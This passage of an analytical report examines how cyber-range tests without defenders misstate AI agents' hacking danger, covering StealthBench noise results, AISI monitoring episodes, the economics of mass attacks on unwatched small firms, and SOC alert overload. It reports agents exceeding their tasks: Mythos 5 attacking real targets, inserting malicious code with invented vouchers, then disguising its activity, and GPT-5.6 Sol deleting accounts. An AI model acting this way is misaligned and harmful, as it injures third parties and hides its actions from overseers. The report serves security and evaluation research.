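| Qwen 3.7 Plus (Alibaba) | 112 | 65% | 41.1% | 24.1% | 37% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 70 | 47% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 15% |
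| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 70 | 59% | 35.7% | 22.9% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 69 | 64% | 34.8% | 29.0% | 45% |
| Trinity Large Thinking (Arcee) | 115 | 41% | 34.8% | 6.1% | 15% |

The paper's main result is that no model exceeded 54% safe success, but this measure counts both reckless runs and unsolved runs as failures. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, fell short of 100% partly because it was reckless and partly because it didn't solve 19% of its runs. To correct an undefended success rate, we need the share of successful runs that the judges objected to, which the last column shows. Across all models, they objected to 189 of 527 successful runs, or 36%.

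Trinity and Nemotron look much more discreet than the rest. Dawson and Wood suggest that these models are cautious and avoid difficult actions as well as reckless ones. A simpler explanation is that weak models mostly solve easy tasks, and here the obvious solution to an easy task tended to be the discreet one. Of Trinity's 40 safe successes, 33 came from four tasks on which the models as a group had safe success rates above 80%.

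The task seems to have mattered more than the model. On one task, every model succeeded discreetly in every run. On another, which required the agent to set up an address for the target to contact, agents succeeded in 70% of runs, and the judges objected to every success. The 36% figure would have been quite different with another choice of 14 tasks, and the 771 runs provide much less evidence than 771 independent observations would.

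"Reckless" also doesn't necessarily mean "likely to be caught". In one task, the agent could prove that it was able to change user accounts by creating a harmless test account. GPT-5.6 Sol instead overwrote the existing accounts and then deleted all five, which any company would notice sooner or later. But the judges also objected when an agent reset an existing customer's password rather than the password of an account it had registered itself. That breaks the rules of a professional engagement, which don't bind a criminal, and it may or may not raise an alert.

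Only some of the criteria concern noise, meaning traces and alerts. The clearest case is a task in which the site limits how fast anyone can send requests and refuses the excess. Agents solved it in 21% of runs, and the judges objected to all of those solves because the agents kept sending requests after the refusals began. But the test software cut off any command after 30 seconds, while some of the site's limits lasted 60. Agents could solve the task discreetly without waiting, but Dawson and Wood think the cut-off may have encouraged agents that had already taken a wrong approach to look for workarounds.

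They also closely read eight reckless sessions in which the agent had written out its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly wrote that it should be careful, meaning that it should not waste its remaining requests. GPT-5.6 Sol solved one task harmlessly, then kept testing and altered an existing project. Under goal-only scoring, nothing an agent does after it has the flag can lower its score. The written reasoning may not reflect what drove the behaviour, and eight hand-picked sessions are not enough to estimate how common these patterns are.

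The judges were unanimous in 88% of sessions, but their verdicts may not be accurate. All three judging models were also among the eight models tested, no human expert checked the verdicts, and Dawson and Wood did not run a real detection product alongside the judges. Some reckless solves would pass unnoticed at most companies, and some of the solves that the judges approved might have set off an alarm. GPT-5.6 Sol ran with its built-in reasoning switched off for technical reasons, so its poor result may not be typical. The test included neither of the models that solved Zero Energy.

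StealthBench is decent evidence that current agents, left to themselves, often do things a careful human intruder would not. It does not provide a factor for adjusting success rates from tests without defenders.

### What real monitoring picked up

Two episodes at AISI involved real monitoring systems instead of judges. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes one of them, in which agents looked for weaknesses in a staging copy of AISI's own research platform. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher should not see. The most impressive attack chained five steps, and one model found it for under £150. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

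The staging copy had the same detection systems as the live platform. The basic alerting product flagged nothing, but a more advanced system, which combined scans of the cloud environment with a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour. It detected repeated attempts to assume credentials (to act with the permissions of another identity) and unexpected network traffic.

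So one product raised no alerts on activity that another partly flagged. We therefore can't estimate the chance of detection from a count of "noisy" actions without knowing what the defender has installed. AISI does not report what share of the activity the better system flagged, or whether it flagged any part of the five-step attack. AISI was running the exercise itself, so it also didn't test whether anyone would have acted on the alerts in time.

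The other episode was an accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of seven models across 122 runs on two ranges. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond their task and took 19 actions on the live internet, some against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it.

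On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

An hour is a fast response, but the activity had begun on 25 July, at least two days before the alert. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took under 16 hours, so an attack that fast would have finished long before anyone at AISI noticed. AISI acknowledges that its general monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and is introducing monitoring of tests as they run.

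AISI's team also had an advantage that a victim would not have. It was watching the machines the agents ran on, not the systems they attacked, so it could stop the agents by shutting down its own computers. A company under attack has to work out which of its machines and accounts the intruder has taken, and then remove it from all of them. The one-hour figure is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a target could respond. On the receiving end, it was people who noticed the attack. A maintainer of the project refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI considers that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

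Taken alone, the cloud exercise would suggest that detection is unreliable, and the July incident that it is rather good. Both are single episodes at one organisation with capable security staff, and most organisations have less security expertise. In both, conspicuous behaviour triggered the alerts, such as repeated attempts to use credentials or unexpected kinds of traffic.

Agents may become more conspicuous when they are stuck. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by legitimate means. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, although some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. In the experiments of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the agent that attacked the range's own infrastructure also did so after failing to reach its targets. The evidence is only a few episodes,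 but if the pattern is general, an agent would make more noise on a well-hardened network than on an easy range with a planted route. Hardening would then make agents easier to detect as well as blocking individual steps, and the noise on an easy range would be a poor guide to the noise on a hard one.

### Habit or limit?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from agents that nobody had asked to be quiet, and an attacker who cares about detection can ask. Dawson and Wood deliberately left discretion out of their prompt to see agents' *default behaviour*, meaning what they do without being asked to be discreet. An agent's *best ability* is what it can do when its instructions, tools and incentives all favour discretion, so an agent may be capable of more discretion than its default behaviour shows.

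Discounting a success rate for the noise an agent makes by default can lower the estimate by more than the lack of a defender raised it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs. Suppose an analyst estimating the danger to a watched network takes the 36% figure for reckless solves from StealthBench, assumes that every reckless solve would be caught, and cuts the success rate from 100% to 64%. Suppose also that the agent, once told that alerts matter, would still reach the goal every time and would get caught in only 10% of runs (an invented figure). The correct rate would then be 90%, so the original estimate was 10 percentage points too high and the discounted one is 26 points too low.

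It is unclear how much of the noise is habit, but some default behaviour does change easily with new instructions. In one experiment, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that their agent had been looking up published solutions, so that only 14 of its flags were legitimate. Adding rules against cheating to the prompt reduced the problem. Looking up answers is not the same as setting off alarms, but agents do both when the scoring allows it.

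The July incident also suggests that agents sometimes try to hide what they are doing without being told to. When somebody publicly challenged the malicious code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. AISI had not expected behaviour of this kind or severity, but Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber safeguards started attacking real targets. The concealment was not very good, since it failed to persuade the people it was aimed at.

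However, some evidence suggests a real limit, including scores of only about 50% on Irregular's evasion tasks. Dawson and Wood also report that agents in real engagements made mistakes of the kind they studied even when explicitly told not to. But Dawson and Wood chose their 11 sessions because each contained a mistake, so the sessions can't show how often instructions fail. Training could explain both observations if it rewards a model for finding the weakness and rarely penalises it for the traces it leaves. The two researchers offer this as a hypothesis and say that their experiment can't test it. If they are right, different training could change this limit.

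Agents are probably better at avoiding notice than their default behaviour suggests, though it's hard to say how much better. The size of this gap matters most for judging what a model *can* do. Default behaviour may be the better guide to what a careless criminal with a standard agent will achieve against a company whose defenders are watching.

### The missing comparison

Testers could settle the question by running the same agent on the same network with and without a penalty for alerts. Monitoring software would record alerts in both conditions, but nobody would respond to them, so every run could continue to its end. The testers would score the agent only on reaching its goal in one condition, and in the other would tell it that each alert lowers its score. They would then compare the success rates and the alerts that came before each success.

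If the alerts fell sharply and the success rate stayed about the same, the noise was mostly habit, and an analyst should lower the undefended success rate only slightly to account for it. If the alerts hardly changed, the agent was probably unable to be quieter, at least with those tools and instructions. If the alerts fell only because the agent gave up more often, the undefended success rate would overstate the danger from careful attackers as well as careless ones, because being careful would make them succeed less often.

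Hassan, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAS*, did something close to this in simulation. Their attackers were programs that learned by trial and error and were much simpler than language models. One training regime switched on intrusion detection and other disruptions from the start, and another phased them in. With everything on from the start, three of the four program designs had negative average scores on all four kinds of network. With the disruptions phased in, all four designs had positive average scores on every kind. The researchers think this happened because an untrained program facing heavy penalties learns to stop early instead of exploring.

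The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detection, because Hassan and colleagues introduced scanning errors, service outages and timeouts at the same time. They also let their programs see how close each machine was to triggering a response, reasoning that a program can't learn discretion from a penalty it can't observe. A language model can at least read in its instructions that alerts count against it, but testers would still have to decide how much to tell it about the alerts it sets off. Showing it every alert would create another source of inflated success, because real intruders rarely see what the defender sees.

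A cheap first test would be to repeat StealthBench with a sentence about discretion added to the prompt. All 771 of the original runs and the judging cost $345, about as much as two median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The new result would still rest on small web tasks and AI judges, but a test on a proper cyber range would cost more. If 36% of successful runs set off an alert by default, testers would need roughly 95 successful runs in each of the two conditions to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, that comes to about $32,000, plus the cost of installing monitoring that resembles what real companies use.

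The comparison might also help distinguish between the most capable models. AISI wrote in April 2026 that ranges without defences would soon stop doing this. Success rates on Zero Energy already don't separate GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, but the number of alerts each model set off might.

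## Cheap attacks on many networks that nobody watches

Nobody interrupts an attack on an unwatched network, so a test without defenders gives roughly the right success rate, provided the test network is about as hard to break into as the real one.

People who argue that these tests understate danger accept the success rate but object to how it is used. Readers who know that a test had no defenders may discount the result for every target, including the many that have no defenders either. Or testers may report how often a model took over one network without estimating how many similar networks an attacker could try. Either mistake makes the estimate of total expected harm too low.

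### Expected harm as a sum

To estimate expected harm over a year, sort the possible targets into classes, such as small unwatched firms and large watched ones. Then

expected harm = Σ (*N* × *A* × *p* × *L*)

where Σ means "add up over all the classes". In each class, *N* is the number of targets, *A* is the average number of attempts per target, *p* is the success rate per attempt and *L* is the average loss per success. A cyber range measures only *p*, and only for one network.

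Suppose a country has 100,000 small unwatched firms. Attackers try one in twenty of them in a year, 30% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $10,000. Expected harm is then $15 million (100,000 × 0.05 × 0.3 × $10,000). An analyst might cut the success rate to 6% to account for defenders, assuming a 5% chance of being stopped at each of 32 steps. That gives $3 million, which is too low by a factor of five because these firms have nobody to stop the attack. If attempts became so cheap that attackers tried every firm once, expected harm would rise to $300 million, even though the model was no better at hacking and its test score had not changed.

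The formula counts every success, so it overcounts the damage if attackers break into the same network again and do no further harm. In that case, the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*A*, should replace *A* × *p*. The difference is negligible when most networks face one attempt or none.

A harder problem is that *p* is an average over a whole class of networks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, which shows that it reliably beats that one network but not what share of other networks it would beat. An analyst therefore can't just multiply the score by the number of companies in a country.

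### How many networks nobody watches

Official surveys give a rough idea of *N*. The latest British one is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Home Office. Of the 2,112 businesses surveyed between August and December 2025, only 32% had used tools designed for security monitoring in the past year. The share rises to 48% if any monitoring of what users do is also counted.

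The survey's estimates imply a population of about 1.4 million businesses. If 52% of them do no monitoring even on the looser measure, that is around 740,000 businesses in one country.

Monitoring is much more common in larger companies. Figures from Spain's national statistics institute (INE) show the same pattern for systems that can detect suspicious activity. Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024) gives an overall figure for firms with at least ten employees. The definitions differ, so the rows below are only loosely comparable.

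| Country and measure | Smallest firms covered | Medium | Large | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: monitoring tools or monitoring of users | – | 80% | 91% | 48% |
| UK: formal incident response plan | 21% | 57% | 76% | 25% |
| Spain: system that can detect suspicious activity | 34% (10–49 staff) | 57% | 82% | 39% |
| Canada: monitoring of networks and business systems | – | – | – | 46% |

The overall figures are low because most businesses are small. The survey's population was about 170,000 small, 30,000 medium-sized and 5,000 large Canadian businesses. If 54% of them did not monitor their systems, that is about 110,000 businesses, of which at most 5,000 are large.

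These percentages probably overstate how many networks are watched, because a company can own a monitoring tool but have nobody reading its alerts at night. In the UK, 48% of businesses did some monitoring, but only 25% had a formal plan for responding to an incident.

The surveys may miss some outsourced monitoring. In the UK, 48% of businesses had an external security provider, and some smaller organisations told the interviewers that their provider could watch or act outside working hours. Such firms may be better watched than their own staff realise. In Canada, 47% of the businesses without security employees explained that they used consultants or contractors to monitor security. The surveys don't give an exact count of unwatched networks, but they make it seem unlikely that most small firms are watched.

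Such surveys are also hard to use as evidence about unwatched firms, because DSIT and the Home Office can count only the breaches that organisations noticed and were willing to report. In their survey, 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack, against 42% of micro businesses, the smallest group. Attackers may well prefer large companies, but large companies are also better at noticing attacks. The data are therefore most likely to miss harm to unwatched networks.

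### What an attempt costs

AI mainly changes *A*. A human intruder can work on only a few networks at a time, while an agent can run in as many copies as someone will pay for.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so $1 million would buy about 5,950 runs. At the median length of 15.4 hours, those runs would take more than ten years in sequence, but 130 copies running in parallel would finish them in a month.

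That figure doesn't apply directly to real targets. AISI's agents ran without safeguards and with a head start. A real attacker has to get round the safeguards or use a weaker model, and then find a way in. The 5,950 real networks would also differ from one another, so there is no reason to expect every attack to succeed.

The $50 price of the fastest run is also incomplete, since Thesis9 describes it as an estimate of compute. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which compares attacking and defending agents by cost, similarly counts the model and paid lookup services but leaves out servers, storage and human analysts' time. A criminal needs servers to attack from, accounts that the AI company hasn't closed, and people to deal with whatever the agents bring back.

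Other differences would make real attacks cheaper than $168. AISI tried to close every way into Zero Energy, and many small firms have not tried to do the same for their networks. An attacker with thousands of targets can also give up early on the difficult ones. *Beyond Success Rate* set a spending limit for each run and counted a run as failed if it went over. Most successful models finished well below the limit. If the same is true of real attacks, a criminal could cap the spending on each network and lose few successes.

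In RAND's June 2026 study, Claude Code solved every hacking puzzle in under an hour and for less than $20 in total, which gives some idea of how cheap it has become to attack easy targets. In the earlier experiment, the 2025 chatbots had made no statistically significant difference to how well human volunteers did on the same puzzles. Sperisen and colleagues gave Claude Code simple prompts with no real security knowledge in them, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that complete novices can probably break into many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. Puzzles are easier than company networks, so the $20, like the $168, is not a good estimate of what a real attack would cost. But the study does show that the attacker's own skill now limits the number of attempts much less.

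Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. If nobody watches a network, nobody cleans up after a break-in, so the next attacker may find a way in already open. Success rates on such networks could then rise with each attempt.

Real attackers may pay less than list prices. According to Martin, the NCSC says attackers' costs have fallen largely because they can combine widely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Security professionals originally wrote these frameworks to test their own defences. An open model also runs on the attacker's own machines, so no AI company can refuse a request or close the account.

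### Six hundred firewalls

The best-documented campaign of this kind took place between 11 January and 18 February 2026. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. AWS's investigators thought the attacker was probably one person or a small group after money, with low to medium technical ability of their own.

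The attacker scanned the internet for FortiGate firewalls whose management page anyone could reach, and tried commonly reused passwords. This worked where the owner had chosen a weak password and required no second proof of identity, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in the firewall itself. Each firewall's configuration file held recoverable passwords for remote access and a description of the network behind it. Scripts written with AI help extracted and sorted this information. The attacker could then log in to the internal network, map it with another AI-written tool and look for the servers that check logins. In several organisations the attacker copied the complete database of account credentials. The attacker also went after backup servers, as criminals often do before encrypting a victim's files and demanding a ransom.

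The attacker used AI to write the tools, plan the attacks and suggest next steps. In one case the attacker gave a commercial model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach the remaining machines. AWS thinks an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. But a person was still directing the operation, so the AI was not an autonomous agent of the kind AISI tests.

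When the standard attacks failed on better-defended networks, the attacker usually moved on to an easier target. Their notes record that owners had patched services and closed ports, and that some attacks didn't fit the victim's software version. They wrote that one confirmed victim's important systems were well protected and offered no way in.

Most of those obstacles are hardening. AWS also mentions "more sophisticated defensive measures" but doesn't report that anyone detected the attacker and removed them. The campaign is therefore good evidence that attackers leave hardened networks for softer ones, but only indirect evidence about monitored networks. Hardened and monitored networks do overlap. In the UK survey, 73% of large businesses had a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, compared with 34% of all businesses, and large businesses are also the ones that monitor their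 networks.

When an attacker moves on from a target, the sum changes as well as the result for that target. If an attacker has a fixed amount of time and gives up on a hard network after one hour instead of ten, they can spend the other nine hours on other networks. A test on a hardened or defended range would record only the failure, but in the real world the extra time slightly raises *A* for the softer networks.

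We can't fill in every term in the formula from this campaign. AWS counts the firewalls that the attacker got into but not the ones they tried, so we can't calculate a success rate. The number of victims is also lower than the 600 firewalls, because some organisations owned several. AWS doesn't report how many victims lost money, or whether the attacker ever deployed ransomware.

AWS's investigators found the campaign because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' data and source code on a server that anyone could read. A more careful attacker would be much harder to study, so the public record probably overrepresents careless ones. The models have also improved since. This attacker couldn't debug a failed attack or adapt when a plan didn't fit, but the agents on Zero Energy did that kind of work. Someone running the same campaign with those agents might not have to move on so often.

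A firm that doesn't monitor its own network can still benefit somewhat from monitoring by others. The more networks a campaign touches, the more likely someone is to notice it and warn the rest. AWS did share technical signs of this campaign with its partners, but it warned that these signs have limited value because the attacker mostly used open-source tools that legitimate testers also use. Such signs are also of little use to a firm that has nobody checking for them.

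It is less clear whether campaigns like this have raised the total number of attacks. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quoted Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, on the danger from old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit at enormous scale, but experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

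These statements are compatible, because criminals who switch from manual methods to AI will raise the number of AI-assisted attacks even if the total stays the same. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that AI is highly likely to help attackers work faster, more efficiently and at greater scale, but unlikely to change their basic goals. It therefore predicts a higher *A* with the same kinds of crime.

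### When small targets become worth attacking

Criminals have mostly had to choose between attacking many victims in the same crude way and studying one valuable victim closely. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models weaken this trade-off. They start from a simple model of an attack's value to a criminal:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a weakness and building the attack

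The cost of studying a program well enough to break it is mostly fixed, regardless of how many people use it. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier. Attackers have therefore concentrated on popular software and left obscure programs alone, even though the obscure ones are less secure. If AI can study programs for much less money, attacks on small groups of users become profitable.

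Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the source code of 200 Chrome browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each and asked it to report any weaknesses. It flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked each one by hand and found that 19 were vulnerable, three of them severely. The search cost $270, or $90 per severe weakness.

An attacker needs to make nine cents per user to recover $90 from an extension with 1,000 users, or a dollar per user if the search cost $1,000. Neither figure includes the human work of checking 54 reports and turning a weakness into a working attack, which the model of the time couldn't do. In May 2025, the researchers considered the attack prohibitively expensive, but they expected prices to fall. They pointed out that GPT-4o mini was already over 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 had been at launch, and better at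 finding passwords in emails.

The developers' reactions suggest that small software is poorly maintained. The researchers reported every weakness they found. One developer replied and fixed the problem, but the others did not answer.

Language models may also increase the profit from each victim. Ordinary ransomware threatens every victim with the loss of their files, and a victim with good backups can refuse to pay. A model can read the files and look for something the victim would pay to keep private. Carlini and colleagues tried this on half a million emails from 150 Enron employees. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords for $1.50, while a language model found more than 600, with fewer false alarms, for $60 to $100. When asked to describe the people one employee wrote to, Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred from his emails that he was having an affair with a colleague. Running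 that model over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

The same paper assumes that if 10% of attempted attacks fail because the model reported a weakness that didn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. This assumption fits unwatched targets particularly well, because a failed attempt there wastes only the money spent on it. On a watched network, a failed attempt may also alert the defender. Unreliable models are therefore much more useful against many unwatched targets than against one watched target, and a low success rate in a test on one network can give a false sense of safety about the rest.

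### Do these networks hold enough to matter?

Small firms have less to lose, which lowers *L*. Canadian spending on recovery from security incidents gives a rough idea of how much less. Businesses there spent about 1.2 billion Canadian dollars on it in 2023. Including firms that had no incident, the average was about $100,000 for each large business, $10,000 for each medium-sized one and $1,800 for each small one.

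There are far more small and medium-sized businesses than large ones, and together they spent about $600 million on recovery, compared with about $500 million for large businesses. Statistics Canada's figures cover scams and other incidents as well as break-ins, and recovery spending is only part of the loss. The data also predate the current generation of agents. Still, they don't support the idea that harm to smaller firms is too small to matter.

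The UK survey doesn't reliably show that the average loss, which the formula needs, is small. The typical (median) business put the cost of its most disruptive breach of the year at £0, but most of these incidents were phishing emails. For cyber crimes other than phishing, the median cost was £250, and a tenth of cases cost £5,000 or more. A few disasters can also make the average much larger than the median. If 99 victims lose £250 each and one loses £1 million, the median is £250 and the average is over £10,000. DSIT and the Home Office warn that a survey of this size can't measure such rare, very expensive incidents well.

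Attackers can also use a small firm to get into a bigger one. Some of the FortiGate break-ins came in clusters, which suggested that a managed service provider, a company that runs other companies' computers, was involved. The damage then includes the clients' losses, and some of those clients may monitor their own networks well. Only 48% of large UK businesses reviewed the security risks from their immediate suppliers.

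### Did older tools already reach them?

Another objection is that weak networks were in danger long before language models. Automated scanners have tried common passwords on exposed devices for years, and the FortiGate attacker got in the same way. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic criminals have little need for new weaknesses, because flaws several years old still give them plenty of victims. The NCSC likewise reported seeing no AI-assisted attacks that used new weaknesses or tools a typical attacker couldn't already get.

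This is a good reason not to attribute the whole sum to AI. To find what a new model adds, an analyst has to calculate the sum with and without the model and take the difference. If scanners already try every exposed firewall once a week, another thousand tries with the same passwords add almost nothing.

AI probably makes more difference once an attacker is inside a network. A scanner can try a password on a million devices, but it can't read an unfamiliar network's configuration and decide which server to attack next. That used to take a person, so criminals could get into far more networks than they had time to exploit. The FortiGate attacker used AI for this work. AI also helps unskilled attackers. As Sperisen and colleagues point out, they used to depend on scripts that better programmers had written, and Claude Code now writes such scripts on request.

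In September 2026, Sanabria also complained that hacking benchmarks leave out costs, and thought that even a five-figure sum might put attackers off. AISI's later figure of $168 for a hardened network resolves much of this complaint, at least for computing costs. Sanabria expected the deterrent to disappear once open models could reliably complete an attack by themselves. The open Chinese model GLM-5.2 already did so occasionally in the benchmark that prompted Sanabria's article, which the consultancy Booz Allen runs on a Windows network.

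### The limits of cashing out

An extortionist who has access to a network still has to contact the victim, negotiate, collect the payment and launder it. If a gang can handle only 50 victims a month, breaking into 5,000 networks won't earn it a hundred times as much as breaking into 50.

The Canadian survey suggests that small victims are not very lucrative. Of the businesses that ransomware affected in 2023, 88% paid nothing, and 84% of those that did pay paid less than C$10,000. If 12% of small victims pay, and always less than C$10,000, the attacker collects on average less than C$1,200 per successful attack, or roughly US$850. At US$168, the price of a Zero Energy run, about one run in five would have to succeed just to cover the computing. The attack is barely worthwhile at that price, but very profitable if attacking a weak network costs US$10.

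The large payments bring in much more money in total. In the same survey, 4% of the victims who paid handed over more than $500,000. Averaged over all victims, including those who paid nothing, these payments come to at least $2,400 per victim, more than twice the maximum possible from all payments under $10,000. The figures rest on a small number of victims, but they fit the view that criminals make much of their money from a few large targets, which are also the most likely to have defenders.

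Access to more networks still helps attackers who can collect money from only a limited number of victims. A gang that can handle 50 victims a month does better choosing them from 5,000 networks than from 100, and a language model can read the stolen files to pick out the richest victims. Models might also take over some of the negotiating. Attackers who want to cause disruption don't need to collect money.

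The attacker's profit also differs from the victim's loss. Poor returns hold down *A*, because criminals make fewer attempts when attacks earn little, but they don't hold down *L*. A firm that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems and may lose weeks of business, even if the attacker earns nothing.

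## What happens when security teams have too many alerts

Monitoring tools and analysts protect a network only if somebody reaches the right alert in time. Mass campaigns hit monitored networks too, and analysts can fall behind on the alerts. An attacker's success rate against an overloaded company could then approach the rate from a test without defenders, so the test would overstate the danger to that company by less than one might expect. Adding a defender doesn't necessarily make the test more accurate, because a defender who faces one attacker and has nothing else to look at could do better than a real security operations center would.

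### From alert to action

The work of a SOC has four stages. In collection, software on machines and network equipment sends records to a central system, which raises an alert when they match a detection rule. In triage, a junior analyst looks at the alert and either closes it or passes it on. In investigation, more experienced analysts work out what the intruder has done and which machines and accounts it controls. Finally, in containment, the SOC responds to the intrusion.

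Alerts mostly wait at triage, where analysts can also dismiss them for good. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a closed alert may get no further review. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert lets the attack continue, which is worse than wasting a colleague's time by wrongly passing it on.

The number of alerts therefore affects both whether a security team detects an attack and whether it responds in time to stop it. An attack is in effect undetected until someone opens the alert, and if that takes a day, the attacker may finish before the team responds.

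### A simple queue

Suppose alerts arrive at random, λ of them a day on average, and a team can deal with μ a day. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of the work on it is

1 / (μ − λ) days

The table applies this to a team that can handle 100 alerts a day. The last column assumes an attack that lasts 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, and triggers an alert at the start.

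| Alerts a day | Average time to deal with an alert | Chance of dealing with it before the attack ends |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.4 hours | 99.8% |
| 99 | 24 hours | 47% |
| 110 | Keeps growing | Close to zero after a month |

If a team can handle 100 alerts a day, going from 90 to 99 a day adds 10% to its work and makes the average delay ten times as long. At 110 a day, the backlog grows by 10 alerts a day and reaches 300, or three days' work, after a month.

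The formula leaves out a lot, most importantly that analysts handle urgent alerts first. Suppose 5 of the 99 daily alerts are urgent and an analyst always takes those next. An urgent alert then takes about half an hour on average, and this hardly changes at 110 alerts a day, because the delay falls on the other alerts. So overload mainly helps attackers whose alerts look routine, which is another reason to find out how quiet agents can be when asked.

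Software can also respond without waiting for an analyst, as Microsoft's product did in the experiment by Prinos and Brush. Microsoft sets that product to full automation by default. Real alerts arrive in bunches. An analyst can close a thousand alerts with the same cause at once, but a bunch with many different causes delays every alert behind it. The 24-hour figure is a long-run average that a queue would take many months to settle into. The formula is useful mainly for showing that a team close to its limit can look fine until a small increase in work causes long delays.

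This shape also matters for estimates of expected harm, which usually multiply the number of attempts by the success rate as if the two were independent. But if many attempts land on the same analysts, for instance at a provider that monitors hundreds of clients, more attempts raise the success rate of each one. An estimate that uses the success rate from a test with a single attacker and an attentive defender would then be too low.

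### What the logs of one SOC contain

The most detailed public figures come from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues. They analysed about 116 million network alerts collected over four years from the nine-person SOC of an American supercomputing centre. Prinos and Brush, among others, cite the study for the finding that analysts face 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, only 0.01% of which relate to true attacks.

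Those numbers come from different periods. The centre averaged 134,738 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020. Between December 2020 and July 2022, when it had better rules and a system that blocked some attackers automatically, the average was 24,965. That system dealt with 45% of these, leaving about 13,764 a day for the analysts.

The 0.01% applies only to the later period and is based on three attacks, which together set off 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts. One attack caused 1,101 of the 1,114, and another caused a single alert on a day with almost 25,000 others. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how many alerts a typical attack causes, though alerts from real attacks are clearly rare.

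If all nine staff had spent eight hours every day only triaging alerts, they would have had about 19 seconds for each of the 13,764 daily alerts. They obviously didn't handle them one at a time, so the raw count is not the arrival rate in the queue formula. At least 49% of the alerts in the later period were "benign triggers", where a rule correctly matched something that had an innocent explanation. More than 2.5 million were notices that logging had failed. Another 27% came from failed attack attempts. Yang and colleagues could not explain the remaining 24%, which may include attacks that nobody noticed.

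In one of the three attacks, an attacker got into a database server at 03:42 one night in November 2021, through an account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning outside machines, but an analyst didn't cut the server off until 07:11, about three and a half hours after the attacker got in. A response that fast would have interrupted even the fastest run on Zero Energy, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, if the agent had set off an alert at the start. The delay may have been due more to the time of night than to the backlog of alerts. In the centre's records, attacks started more often outside working hours, but staff discovered most of them during the day, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning.

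Overload was not the only reason attacks were missed. Of the 11 successful attacks in the four years, 4 set off no relevant network alert, so even a team with unlimited time to check these alerts would have missed them. The centre's other tools, its users or outsiders had to find them.

The study suggests that successful attacks make overload worse by adding alerts to the queue while taking analysts away from it. Of the attacks with a record of who investigated, 65% needed two or more analysts, and in the 28 cases with usable dates the investigation took 53 days on average. The data come from one unusually open research network and cover only network alerts. Yang and colleagues had no access to the SOC's endpoint alerts, so its full load was higher.

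### Alerts that nobody reads

Surveys cover many more organisations, in much less detail. Antipov's article in the Russian trade press, *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (2026), describes a February 2026 survey by the security company Vectra AI. The 1,450 specialists surveyed reported an average of nearly 3,000 alerts a day and said that 63% went unhandled. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a similar survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Respondents reported an average of 4,330 alerts a day and seven staff, and said that they investigated 37% of alerts.

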